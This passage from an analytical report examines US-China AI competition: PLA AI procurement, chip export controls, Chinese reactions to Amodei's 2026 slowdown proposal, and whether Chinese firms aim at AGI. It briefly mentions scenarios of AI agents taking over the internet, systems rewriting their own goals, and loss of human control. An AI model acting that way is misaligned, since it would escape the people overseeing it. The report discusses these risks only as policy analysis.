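| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests for AI bids in 2023 and 2024 | Mostly modest projects, often with three to six months to deliver |
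| Costello | Over 3,800 records, 2019 to 2025 | Buyers kept naming banned Nvidia chips, through a network of 374 companies |

The sums are small compared with China's military spending, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 awards with published prices came to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. These figures come from public notices, and secret programmes could be far larger. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, which suggests that the PLA uses open tenders to try out ideas from companies it has not worked with.

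Some of the PLA's requests are clearly aimed at the United States, and many of these are for technology to detect American ships and submarines or counter American space systems. Others would be useful against almost anyone, such as a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The PLA also wants software that uses news and social media to predict political tension. Probasco and colleagues warn that such software could complicate crisis management, because American officials would not know how it was interpreting their signals.

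Since 2025, the PLA has taken up commercial language models quickly. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of documents from a six-month period requesting tools built on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests to use them for translation, analysing flight paths, controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and "psychological attack". A congressional report of November 2026 adds models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax and some more routine uses, including medical records, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The report also says that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, but does not say what they discussed.

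American models also help the PLA. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

A request for bids is evidence that a military unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that soldiers use it. Patents are even weaker evidence, because an institute can patent an idea without building anything. For example, Recorded Future (2025) describes a state arms institute's patent application for training a military model on intelligence that includes intercepted signals and reports from human spies.

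### Before and after the American measures

China's military doctrine did not obviously change after the US restrictions. The 2019 defense white paper came out two months after Huawei was added to the Entity List, but Xi had already adopted intelligentization in 2017. In October 2022, nine days after the chip controls appeared, Xi used his report to the party congress to call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces. Officials spend months drafting that report, so the timing is weak evidence that he was responding to the controls.

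Lim's study of the PLA's official newspaper covers a longer period. He searched more than 145,000 articles and found that the number about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, an average increase of about 15% a year. Totals for two years don't show whether coverage jumped after a particular American measure, and ChatGPT would have increased it in any case.

Purchasing is harder to compare over time. McFaul and colleagues count 1,039 AI awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. But both periods came after the October 2022 chip controls, and the 2020 study used a different sample, so these figures don't show whether the PLA's demand changed after the controls.

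The evidence on chips is better. An earlier CSET study, *Silicon Twist*, found that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips in the military purchases it examined, and that Chinese leaders already saw this dependence as a weakness. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found no significant fall in AI chip purchases by military-linked bodies after the 2022 export controls. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* reports that WireScreen found 540 requests for particular chip models, nearly half for Nvidia's A100 and A800. After the controls, the PLA turned to a wider range of suppliers, including firms with a single employee.

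Datenna and WireScreen sell this kind of analysis. The records do not show whether the restricted chips arrived, so WireScreen's conclusion that the controls "did not stop" military access is too strong. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, dismisses the matter as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and says China has plenty of its own chips for military use.

The controls may also have pushed the PLA towards Chinese chips. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, and a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2025) found that military affiliates were seeking and using Huawei's chips. Yet in May 2025 a PLA laboratory still sought 16 Nvidia H100s, and Costello found that sellers often hid American chips in servers they called domestic. Military engineers, like those at Alibaba and ByteDance, apparently want to use Nvidia's chips more than Beijing wants them to.

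The clearest change in what the PLA asks for came in 2025, when it rushed to use DeepSeek. This followed the Chinese company's release of a model that city governments were also adopting quickly. Americans were talking more about an AI race at the time, but the release of a good free model is enough to explain the PLA's rush.

### Chen Yixin and the American cyber models

New American models may alarm Beijing more than American restrictions do. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a government magazine. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to Chinese infrastructure.

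JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) summarizes the six risks in Chen's essay. One is cyber attack, where Chen argues that AI models make it faster to find software flaws and write malicious code. He says some countries and organizations can now find flaws in bulk, link them into an attack path and carry out complex hacks automatically. Another risk is that countries with an AI lead use entity lists and technology controls to hold others back. He also cites the US and Israeli conflict with Iran as evidence that AI is moving from a supporting role in war to a key one.

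His first concern, however, is that hostile forces will use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up political opposition. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) also describes social stability as his chief worry. Chen's ministry catches spies and protects the Party, so he has a professional interest in describing such threats. A foreign model that finds flaws in power grids also strengthens the ministry's case for more authority.

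Still, the cyber threat he describes is real. The owner of a model that finds software flaws can use it to repair their own software or break into someone else's, and outsiders can't tell which the owner intends. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese defenders cannot use them to find flaws before attackers do. Even if the Chinese government wanted only to protect its own networks, it would have good reason to build an equivalent model, which Americans would then have the same reason to fear.

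Chen's recommendations are less aggressive than his diagnosis. He calls for stronger AI security and repeats Xi's existing policy of self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach" (translation by Cowhig, 2026). Chinese work on AI for hacking also predates Mythos. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui was already asking for a training system that would link to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The essay is therefore good evidence of alarm, but to show a reaction, analysts would need to find new budgets or a jump in such requests after the American models appeared.

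### What limits China accepts

China has argued for limits on military AI for years. In a December 2021 position paper, it asked all countries, especially large powers, to develop military AI cautiously and to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. China's deputy envoy to the United Nations, Sun Lei, repeated the point in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

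Beijing has been warier of specific commitments. It endorsed the general statement from an international conference on military AI in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed one from Seoul in September 2024. In a 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, it listed the features that make such a weapon unacceptable, including that it kills indiscriminately and can't be stopped once launched. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely constrain China.

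In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made that promise in 2022, but China had not. Trump and Xi went further in 2026, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean approving each strike, or switching on a system that then chooses hundreds of targets.

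The PLA gives up little by making such promises. Lim found 45 articles in its newspaper in 2018, and 153 in 2025, on the need for human commanders to have the final say over AI. The Communist Party fears disloyal generals, and it has little wish to hand its weapons to software it may not fully control either. The pledges are therefore weak evidence that China would hold back for the sake of better relations. Both governments may still keep the pledges because doing so suits them.

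### Where a security dilemma fits

Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. By that standard, cyber-capable AI is the strongest case for the spiral critique. The same model can be used for attack and defense, a minister has said publicly that two American products frighten him, and Chinese soldiers are experimenting with similar tools. However, evidence that this fear has increased China's effort is missing.

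The PLA's search for ways to detect American submarines is even more clearly a response to the United States, but it may not come from a security dilemma. In a security dilemma as Jervis describes it, both states mainly want to be safe. If Beijing intends to take Taiwan and Washington intends to prevent it, their aims conflict, and each would keep arming even if it understood the other perfectly.

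The case is weakest for the chip controls and blacklists. They gave Chinese leaders another reason to distrust foreign suppliers, but there is no good evidence that they made the PLA want more AI. The PLA wanted Nvidia's chips before the controls and kept asking for them afterwards. Lifting the controls would probably not reduce that demand, and would make it easier to satisfy.

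## How Chinese officials and scholars explain the competition

Chinese officials give four main reasons for developing AI: economic growth, national security, freedom from foreign control and a larger say in global rules. Only freedom from foreign control directly concerns what the United States does. Chinese scholars say more about American motives than officials do, and they disagree over whether American restraint would change anything.

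### What officials say

Chinese officials and scholars usually cite economic growth first. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, Matt Sheehan says that Xi Jinping sees AI as an "across-the-board enabler" of many industries. Sheehan adds that Americans tend to judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer, while China's leaders do not start from that question. But Xi has also described AI as a contest, telling a Politburo study session in October 2018 that developing it faster would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. The same argument appeared in the 2017 plan, so Chinese leaders have cited both growth and competition for years.

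"Security" has a wider meaning in Chinese official language than in English. Since 2014, Xi's concept of national security has included the Party's hold on power, the economy and culture as well as defence. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) that China puts "equal emphasis on development and security". He may have meant security against online rumours or software that escapes human control as much as against American weapons.

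Officials mention the United States most when they talk about foreign control. In May 2018, six weeks after the ZTE ban, Xi told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging. China's 2006 science plan had already said that the country could not buy them, so the ban gave Xi a new example for an old argument. In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, he said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. Chinese leaders seldom name the United States so directly. Xi was complaining that American policy made China's development harder, not claiming that China develops AI because of that policy.

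China's diplomacy shows that it wants a larger say in global rules. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. He spoke three days after the White House published its AI plan, but his government had almost certainly begun planning the organization before then. In October 2026, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the keynote speech at a forum on global governance attended by nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries. Hu (2026), in *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*, reports that AI was a major topic. A country with weak AI has little to offer at such meetings, so the wish for influence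 gives Beijing a reason to keep up with the leading country in AI even if that country is friendly.

In a speech at Davos in January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would avoid "unrestrained international competition." He also compared AI safety to the brakes on a car, and said that a driver who cannot control the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. The analogy implies that China wants safety partly so that it can develop AI quickly, so Ding rejected recklessness but left room for a great deal of competition.

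If officials mean what they say, most of China's AI effort would continue without American pressure, because China would still want growth and influence. But officials also have a reason to describe the effort this way, since a government that wants foreign customers and a leading international role will prefer to talk about development rather than beating other countries.

### How scholars explain American behaviour

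One common Chinese explanation is that the United States is a declining power trying to hold on to its position. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the nationalistic state newspaper Global Times, quotes three people who take this view. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade says that American politicians and technology companies both treat AI as the key to preserving US hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. To support them, the article cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

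People who hold this view would probably treat American restraint as a pause or a trick. But their explanation is hard to test. The article's experts see a wish to contain China behind two opposite American positions, Dario Amodei's call to slow AI down and House Speaker Mike Johnson's refusal to consider a moratorium. If every American position counts as containment, we can't use the theory to predict which one would change China's behavior. Global Times also chooses whom to quote. Li and Ma comment on trade and industry, and the third expert, Zhou Mi, works at a research academy under the commerce ministry.

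Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known international relations scholars, gives a less accusatory account. In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020), he argues that the United States and China are now the two leading powers and that the core of their rivalry is digital technology rather than ideology, which was the core of the Cold War. In his view, they would compete for technological advantage even if neither misunderstood the other. If he is right, kinder American language would make little difference, because China's concern is how strong American AI is.

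*Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports a warning from Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, that China could lose its technological sovereignty in an existential contest with the United States. Most of Huang's recommendations, however, concern China's own institutions. He wants leading companies to take over basic AI research from state universities, which he thinks judge scientists by rigid bureaucratic measures. Someone could want that reform without caring about the United States, but the threat of losing to a rival makes it sound more urgent.

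Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist, thinks the central government does something similar. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), he argues that Beijing presents AI as a matter of national security largely to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. If he is right, the number of official statements about foreign threats is a poor measure of how threatened China's leaders feel.

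Other scholars think the two countries misread each other. Li Bin, a physicist and arms control specialist at Tsinghua, argues in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016, edited with Tong Zhao) that American strategists look for hostile actors, while Chinese strategists look for weaknesses in their own country, above all technological backwardness. A familiar Chinese saying is that those who fall behind get beaten. China therefore studied new kinds of nuclear weapon partly to make sure it understood them. It studied the neutron bomb but never deployed it, although an American who saw only the research would have had good reason to expect that it would.

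Li was writing about nuclear weapons, but the argument applies fairly well to AI. If China fears backwardness, it will follow each American advance to find out what the technology can do, whether or not the United States is hostile. Reassurance about American intentions would do little to ease that fear.

Zhou Mi, whom Qi quotes among the critics of US hegemony, also thinks Americans misread other countries' intentions. In his view, they expect other countries to act as the United States would, and so assume that any country that gets ahead will push them down. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, says in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) that Washington fears China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down or regulated more, and that Washington is sidelining safety as a result. Both men attribute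 the misperception to the American side, and neither discusses what in China's conduct, such as military-civil fusion, might have alarmed Washington. Their accounts therefore cover only half of Jervis's spiral model, in which both sides misread each other.

Finally, some see AI as a danger to both countries. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, argued in *Together, the U.S. and China Can Reduce the Risks from AI* (2020) that their governments should agree on limits to the military use of AI. This position is compatible with the others. Zhou Mi complains about American zero-sum thinking and concludes that no country can handle AI's challenges alone. A Chinese scholar can believe that Washington wants to contain China and still want an agreement with it, just as American and Soviet arms controllers wanted agreements with a rival.

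Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025) describes a growing number of AI sceptics in Chinese media, universities and policy circles. They worry about uncoordinated projects, overhyped technology, lost jobs and wasted money. Fu says foreign studies of the AI race often overlook them. These worries are reasons to spend less on AI, and like many of the reasons to spend more, they would exist whatever Washington did.

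### How American race language travels

American officials have for years described AI as a race with China. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The White House called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race* and compared the task to the space race. On 13 September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

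Chinese state media often quote such statements, usually as evidence against the speaker. In Global Times, Chen uses Trump's remark to argue that Washington puts beating China ahead of safety, and China Daily has criticized Americans for treating AI as a winner-take-all contest. Chinese writers can cite the 2021 and 2025 documents in the same way. Because the official American titles mention winning, these writers don't have to prove that Washington thinks in those terms.

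The underlying Chinese arguments do not seem to have come from American language. China's 2017 plan referred to international competition and first-mover advantage four years before the commission reported. Americans had also used that plan to make their case. Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, that treated the contest as at least as important as the space race. For about a decade, writers in each country have quoted the other country's ambitions to justify their own.

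Much American writing about the competition also gets less attention in China than its authors might expect. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* finds that Western essays on transformative AI are freely accessible in China and that major technology and finance outlets cover them. But *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about deterrence between the United States and China, attracted less attention. AI Frontiers suggests that its topic is more sensitive, and less interesting to readers who mainly want to know what the technology will do. It concludes that the Chinese state currently has no coherent account of transformative AI. If so, Western ideas and Western insults both have some room to influence the debate.

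Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology is the best example of an American statement that mattered in China. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* explains that it recalled the Opium Wars, when Britain fought to keep selling the drug in China and began what Chinese people call the Century of Humiliation. The remark may have hardened regulators against Nvidia's H20, but a harder line also suited Huawei.

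### The test of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, Anthropic's chief executive published a proposal that combined what many Chinese scholars say they want, a slower and safer race, with what they most resent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down.

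Amodei also wrote that slowing down worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he thought the United States could slow down only as far as its lead allowed, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He therefore asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop smuggling, restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad and crack down on distillation. He wrote that these measures, if done well, would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. This is a lead-then-share strategy with a slowdown added, consistent with the paper Anthropic had published in May.

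The Chinese replies differed according to what people were answering.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Responding to | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 September | Global Times and China Daily | Amodei's essay | A "Cold War script" that would exclude China from making the rules |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | A question about the essay | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" harm AI governance |
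| 15 September | Guo Jiakun | A question about American calls to slow down, and about AI's risks | Countries should promptly strengthen safeguards against loss of control, with the UN as the main channel |
| Early December | Gao Wen and Gong Ke, senior AI experts | The same calls, at a forum in Hong Kong | Development comes first, with limits on particular kinds of system |

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve mentions of China in the essay. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by trying to slow China down while asking for its cooperation. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that a company gains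 policy importance and a higher valuation when people believe its product will decide the fate of nations.

These objections also appeared outside China. Global Times took some of its material from the BBC, The Atlantic and an American investor, all of whom reported or shared the suspicion that Amodei was marketing his product. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, had already compared the company's claims about China to religious dogma. An AI governance centre at Fudan University had likewise examined the commercial interests behind Amodei's June essay, months before Beijing commented.

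Some foreign reporting made the official response look harsher than it was. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the ministry seems to have been talking about American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which, according to Global Times, it had responded to a few days before the essay appeared.

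Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, studied the reaction over the following two months in official statements, the technology press and private conversations. They found more scepticism than rejection. Much of the coverage in Chinese business and technology media factually reported what various American executives had said. Some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that anyone could make a slowdown work. A few influential people in China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about the risks of the most advanced models and interested in slowing down as one response.

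The Carnegie researchers found that Chinese officials objected far more to how Amodei talked about China than to the proposed slowdown. They think this was predictable, because the Communist Party will always answer an attack on itself before a policy proposal. Their private conversations with officials and scholars are useful evidence, since people can admit doubts there that they would not publish, but those who talk to Carnegie are probably more open to cooperation than those who don't.

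Chinese engineers had reacted similarly to Amodei before. In early 2025, he wrote about DeepSeek and called for tighter chip controls. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reported that many people in chat groups used by leading Chinese engineers and investors thought he was not entirely wrong, but had left out inconvenient facts and sounded small-minded.

At the Hong Kong forum in December, the sceptics partly agreed with Amodei. The speakers were senior scientists and scholars, not government leaders, as the headline of Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* suggests. Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should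 set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Yet Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. By then Amodei was proposing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would cover some of the same systems. Gong wanted developers to report serious incidents, as airlines do.

### Would a call without chip restrictions have gone down better?

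Guo Jiakun's answers on two consecutive days suggest that his tone depended on the question. On Monday, a journalist asked him about an essay that attacked China, and he called it fearmongering. On Tuesday, a journalist asked about the calls to slow down in general, and he talked about preventing loss of control. He was speaking for the same ministry both times, and little besides the question had changed. However, the ministry may also have decided overnight to sound more constructive, with the summit nine days away and a new version of China's AI safety framework to promote.

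Earlier, in June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also said that safety might require slowing down. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese media covered these statements, but that they drew no official response and started no major policy debate. So when a call to slow down doesn't come with an attack on China, Chinese officials may leave it unanswered instead of responding with hostility.

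Removing the chip restrictions would have removed the most offensive part of Amodei's proposal, but China would still have had a reason to hesitate, because an equal slowdown preserves the American lead. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind. If both countries halve their pace, Chinese laboratories will need twelve months to reach today's American level, and the Americans will then be as far ahead in ability as they are now. If the chip restrictions in Amodei's proposal instead cut China's pace to 40% of normal while the American pace is still halved, Chinese laboratories will need fifteen months, and the gap will have grown from six months' worth of normal progress to seven and a half.

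By the same arithmetic, China would catch up in a year if the United States halved its pace while China kept going at full speed, which is why Amodei wanted the restrictions. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was that China might refuse to slow down.

Peter Salib, a law professor, believes China will not agree to any arrangement that keeps it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he concludes that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A critic of American pressure could start from the same belief and conclude that Washington should offer China a chance to catch up. Neither conclusion follows from the September replies, which show what Chinese officials dislike but not what they would accept.

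Without the chip restrictions, the Chinese who privately favour slowing down would have found it easier to say so, and officials would probably have replied politely, but they probably would not have agreed. Gao and Gong object to slowing AI development in general, and Ma Jihua doubts that any American company would really do it. Amodei and Altman have since said that their companies did slow their internal work, which in Altman's case put his company at a real competitive disadvantage, but outsiders in Beijing cannot easily check this.

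Despite the harsh words of September, Xi and Trump met later that month, and their governments then announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. It is unclear whether either is working yet. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at a Shanghai conference that summer, suggests that removing Chinese organizations from the Entity List might help cooperation. Chinese participants complained most about export controls and the list, and removal was the goodwill gesture they asked for most often. They described it as a small concession for Washington that would be highly symbolic for Beijing.

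In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Amodei had called for action on this in his essay, though the Commerce Department had its own reasons for acting. Chinese readers who had seen his essay as a preview of American policy could now feel they had been right.

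## Whether Beijing and Chinese companies are aiming at AGI

Several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and by late 2026 some were using their models to help develop the next ones. The Chinese government pays for some AGI research and has invested in DeepSeek, but it has not organized its AI policy around reaching AGI first. People who argue about whether "China" is racing often mean only the government or only the companies.

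### The case that Beijing is not racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out in The Wire China (*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*) that China has no central AGI project and that its policies have more practical aims. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's 2025 debate makes the same points.

The nearest thing to a central project was the AI megaproject that came out of the 2017 plan. According to the sceptic, the government spent only about $300 million on it, spread across dozens of small research projects. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave Beijing an obvious opportunity to do more. Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supposedly to discuss the government's annual work report. But the report offered only the AI+ initiative, repeated from the previous year's report, and a promise to use large models more widely, including in phones and computers. When Xi Jinping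 met technology executives, the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD.

Later events mostly support the sceptic's view of the government. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 gives general AI half a sentence, and Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips that Chinese laboratories wanted. However, a government can centre its policy on applications and still pursue AGI.

### The case that AGI has become state strategy

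Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a Jamestown Foundation brief, that Beijing is aiming at AGI. In his account, everyday uses of AI bring growth and political legitimacy, while advanced research could give China general AI that no foreigner controls. The two efforts support each other, so heavy spending on applications is not evidence against an AGI programme.

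Johnson sees evidence that Beijing is aiming at AGI in the 2017 plan's list of research topics and in a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted zones. He also lists local and scientific programmes that use the term 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). In 2020, the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in general AI in 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai began a programme that covers robots, scientific AI and brain-inspired AI.

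The Beijing institute is the strongest evidence here, because its stated goal is human-like intelligence and the state supports it. Much of the rest depends on a Chinese term that can also mean general-purpose AI. The two competitions were for applications. Johnson says an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 wrote AGI into national industrial strategy, but the passage he quotes is about general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and their use in manufacturing. He also describes the AI+ targets as linked to AGI, but they measure the adoption of devices and agents.

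Stronger evidence came in June 2026, when the national AI fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, and the other investors included Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The state has now put money into a laboratory whose founder says it exists to build AGI. But a fund manager could want a share of China's most famous AI company without believing that AGI is near.

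Johnson is right that Beijing will pay for AGI research, and the sceptic gives this too little weight. But the evidence Johnson cites doesn't show that reaching AGI first is Beijing's main aim in AI, as it would be in a race.

### What the companies say and do

Some Chinese companies wanted to build AGI before ChatGPT and the US chip controls. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in June 2021, 16 months before the chip controls, Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters and said it aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model. A national laboratory led by Baidu had announced a research platform for general AI in 2017.

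Liang made the most detailed recent statement at the 2026 investor meeting. The Chinese outlet Elsewhere gathered 52 of his remarks from several people and published them in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), warning that some of the wording is approximate. The table combines these remarks with statements in ChinaTalk's debate, Qian's essay on Chinese routes to AGI, and 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October 2026 survey of Chinese work on self-improving AI.

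| Company | What its leader says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI is the only main line of work, and products are by-products | Builds models for its own researchers first, and publishes them |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | The next generation of models should train itself | Uses its models to improve the software that runs them |
| Moonshot | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" | Trains very large models for long tasks, such as Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters |
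| MiniMax | The road to AGI is like the Long March | Sells models that handle text, sound and video, and writes most of its new code with AI |
| Alibaba | AGI is the ultimate goal, and superintelligence comes after it | Sells cloud computing, publishes the Qwen models and builds AI for robots |

Talk of AGI attracts investors and engineers, so what a company gives up to pursue AGI is better evidence of its aims than what it says. DeepSeek has given up the most. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says it will not make video generators or try to become the next ByteDance, and that it is still far from turning fully to commerce. Alibaba gives up little, because it can sell computing power whether or not AGI arrives. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, gives a commercial reason for its interest in AGI. He says wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most of what people do would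 create the world's largest industry.

Not all Chinese technology leaders agree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should concentrate on practical problems and leave philosophical questions about superhuman machines to the Americans.

### General intelligence with a body

Many Chinese scientists think that AI cannot become generally intelligent by processing text and code alone. Text contains only what people have already written down, whereas a robot can push a cup and learn from what happens. Qian describes this approach as a three-part loop. A model takes in language, images and other signals. It uses a "world model" to predict how its surroundings will change if it acts. A robot then acts, and the difference between the prediction and the result becomes training data.

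Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began studying robots of this kind in the 1980s, expects AI first to converse with people, then to act in virtual worlds, and finally to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, thinks AI needs robots in order to understand the physical world, although he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute that Johnson cites, wants AI to live among people and learn values from their example.

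The theory that AGI depends on robots suits China's circumstances. It makes China's factories an advantage, and a slower route gives Chinese chipmakers time to improve. China's shortage of chips could decide the contest if AGI depended mainly on automating software research instead. Qian thinks scarcity, state policy and real conviction have all shaped the theory. She adds that American laboratories, which have plenty of chips and few factories, believe in a route that is equally convenient for them.

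An AGI effort of this kind would be hard for Americans to recognize, especially if they looked only for huge computing clusters and the word "AGI". Local governments in China have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, some of them with human operators guiding their movements. An analyst would reasonably classify such a centre as industrial policy, and Qian thinks the officials who fund it probably have labour shortages in mind. But recordings of the robots' practice could also help to train a general model.

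This argument can also go too far, because if any robot factory might be part of an AGI effort, building robot factories is not evidence that such an effort exists. A useful check would be where the factories' data goes. If each manufacturer keeps its recordings to improve its own machines, the work belongs to AI+. If one laboratory collects recordings from many places and uses them to train a single model for many kinds of task, the case for an AGI effort becomes much stronger.

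Not all the leading companies believe that the route to AGI runs through robots. Zhipu focuses on coding agents. DeepSeek bet on multimodality in 2025, but at the 2026 meeting Liang called it only a component and said that world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He expects AI to learn continuously first, then speed up AI research, and only then master robots. The first two steps are close to the route that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

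### What each country spends

American companies spend far more on computing for AI than Chinese companies do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings, or about $163 billion a quarter. There is no reliable Chinese total for the year. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) puts the combined AI capital spending of Alibaba and Tencent at about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) in the second quarter, and their total capital spending in the third quarter was similar. The four American companies are spending about nine times as much as the two Chinese ones.

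The comparison leaves out ByteDance, Huawei and China's state-owned telecoms operators, as well as SpaceX and other large American builders of data centres. But even if the rest of China spent as much as Alibaba and Tencent together, the four American companies would still spend more than four times as much as the whole country. Because American companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, they probably also get more computing power for each dollar.

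### Lack of will or lack of chips

Chinese companies may be spending less because they are less eager to build AGI, or because they cannot buy what they would need. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's sceptic blamed a lack of belief, arguing that no investor would pay to bring China's scattered chips together. At the time, none of the main Chinese start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek.

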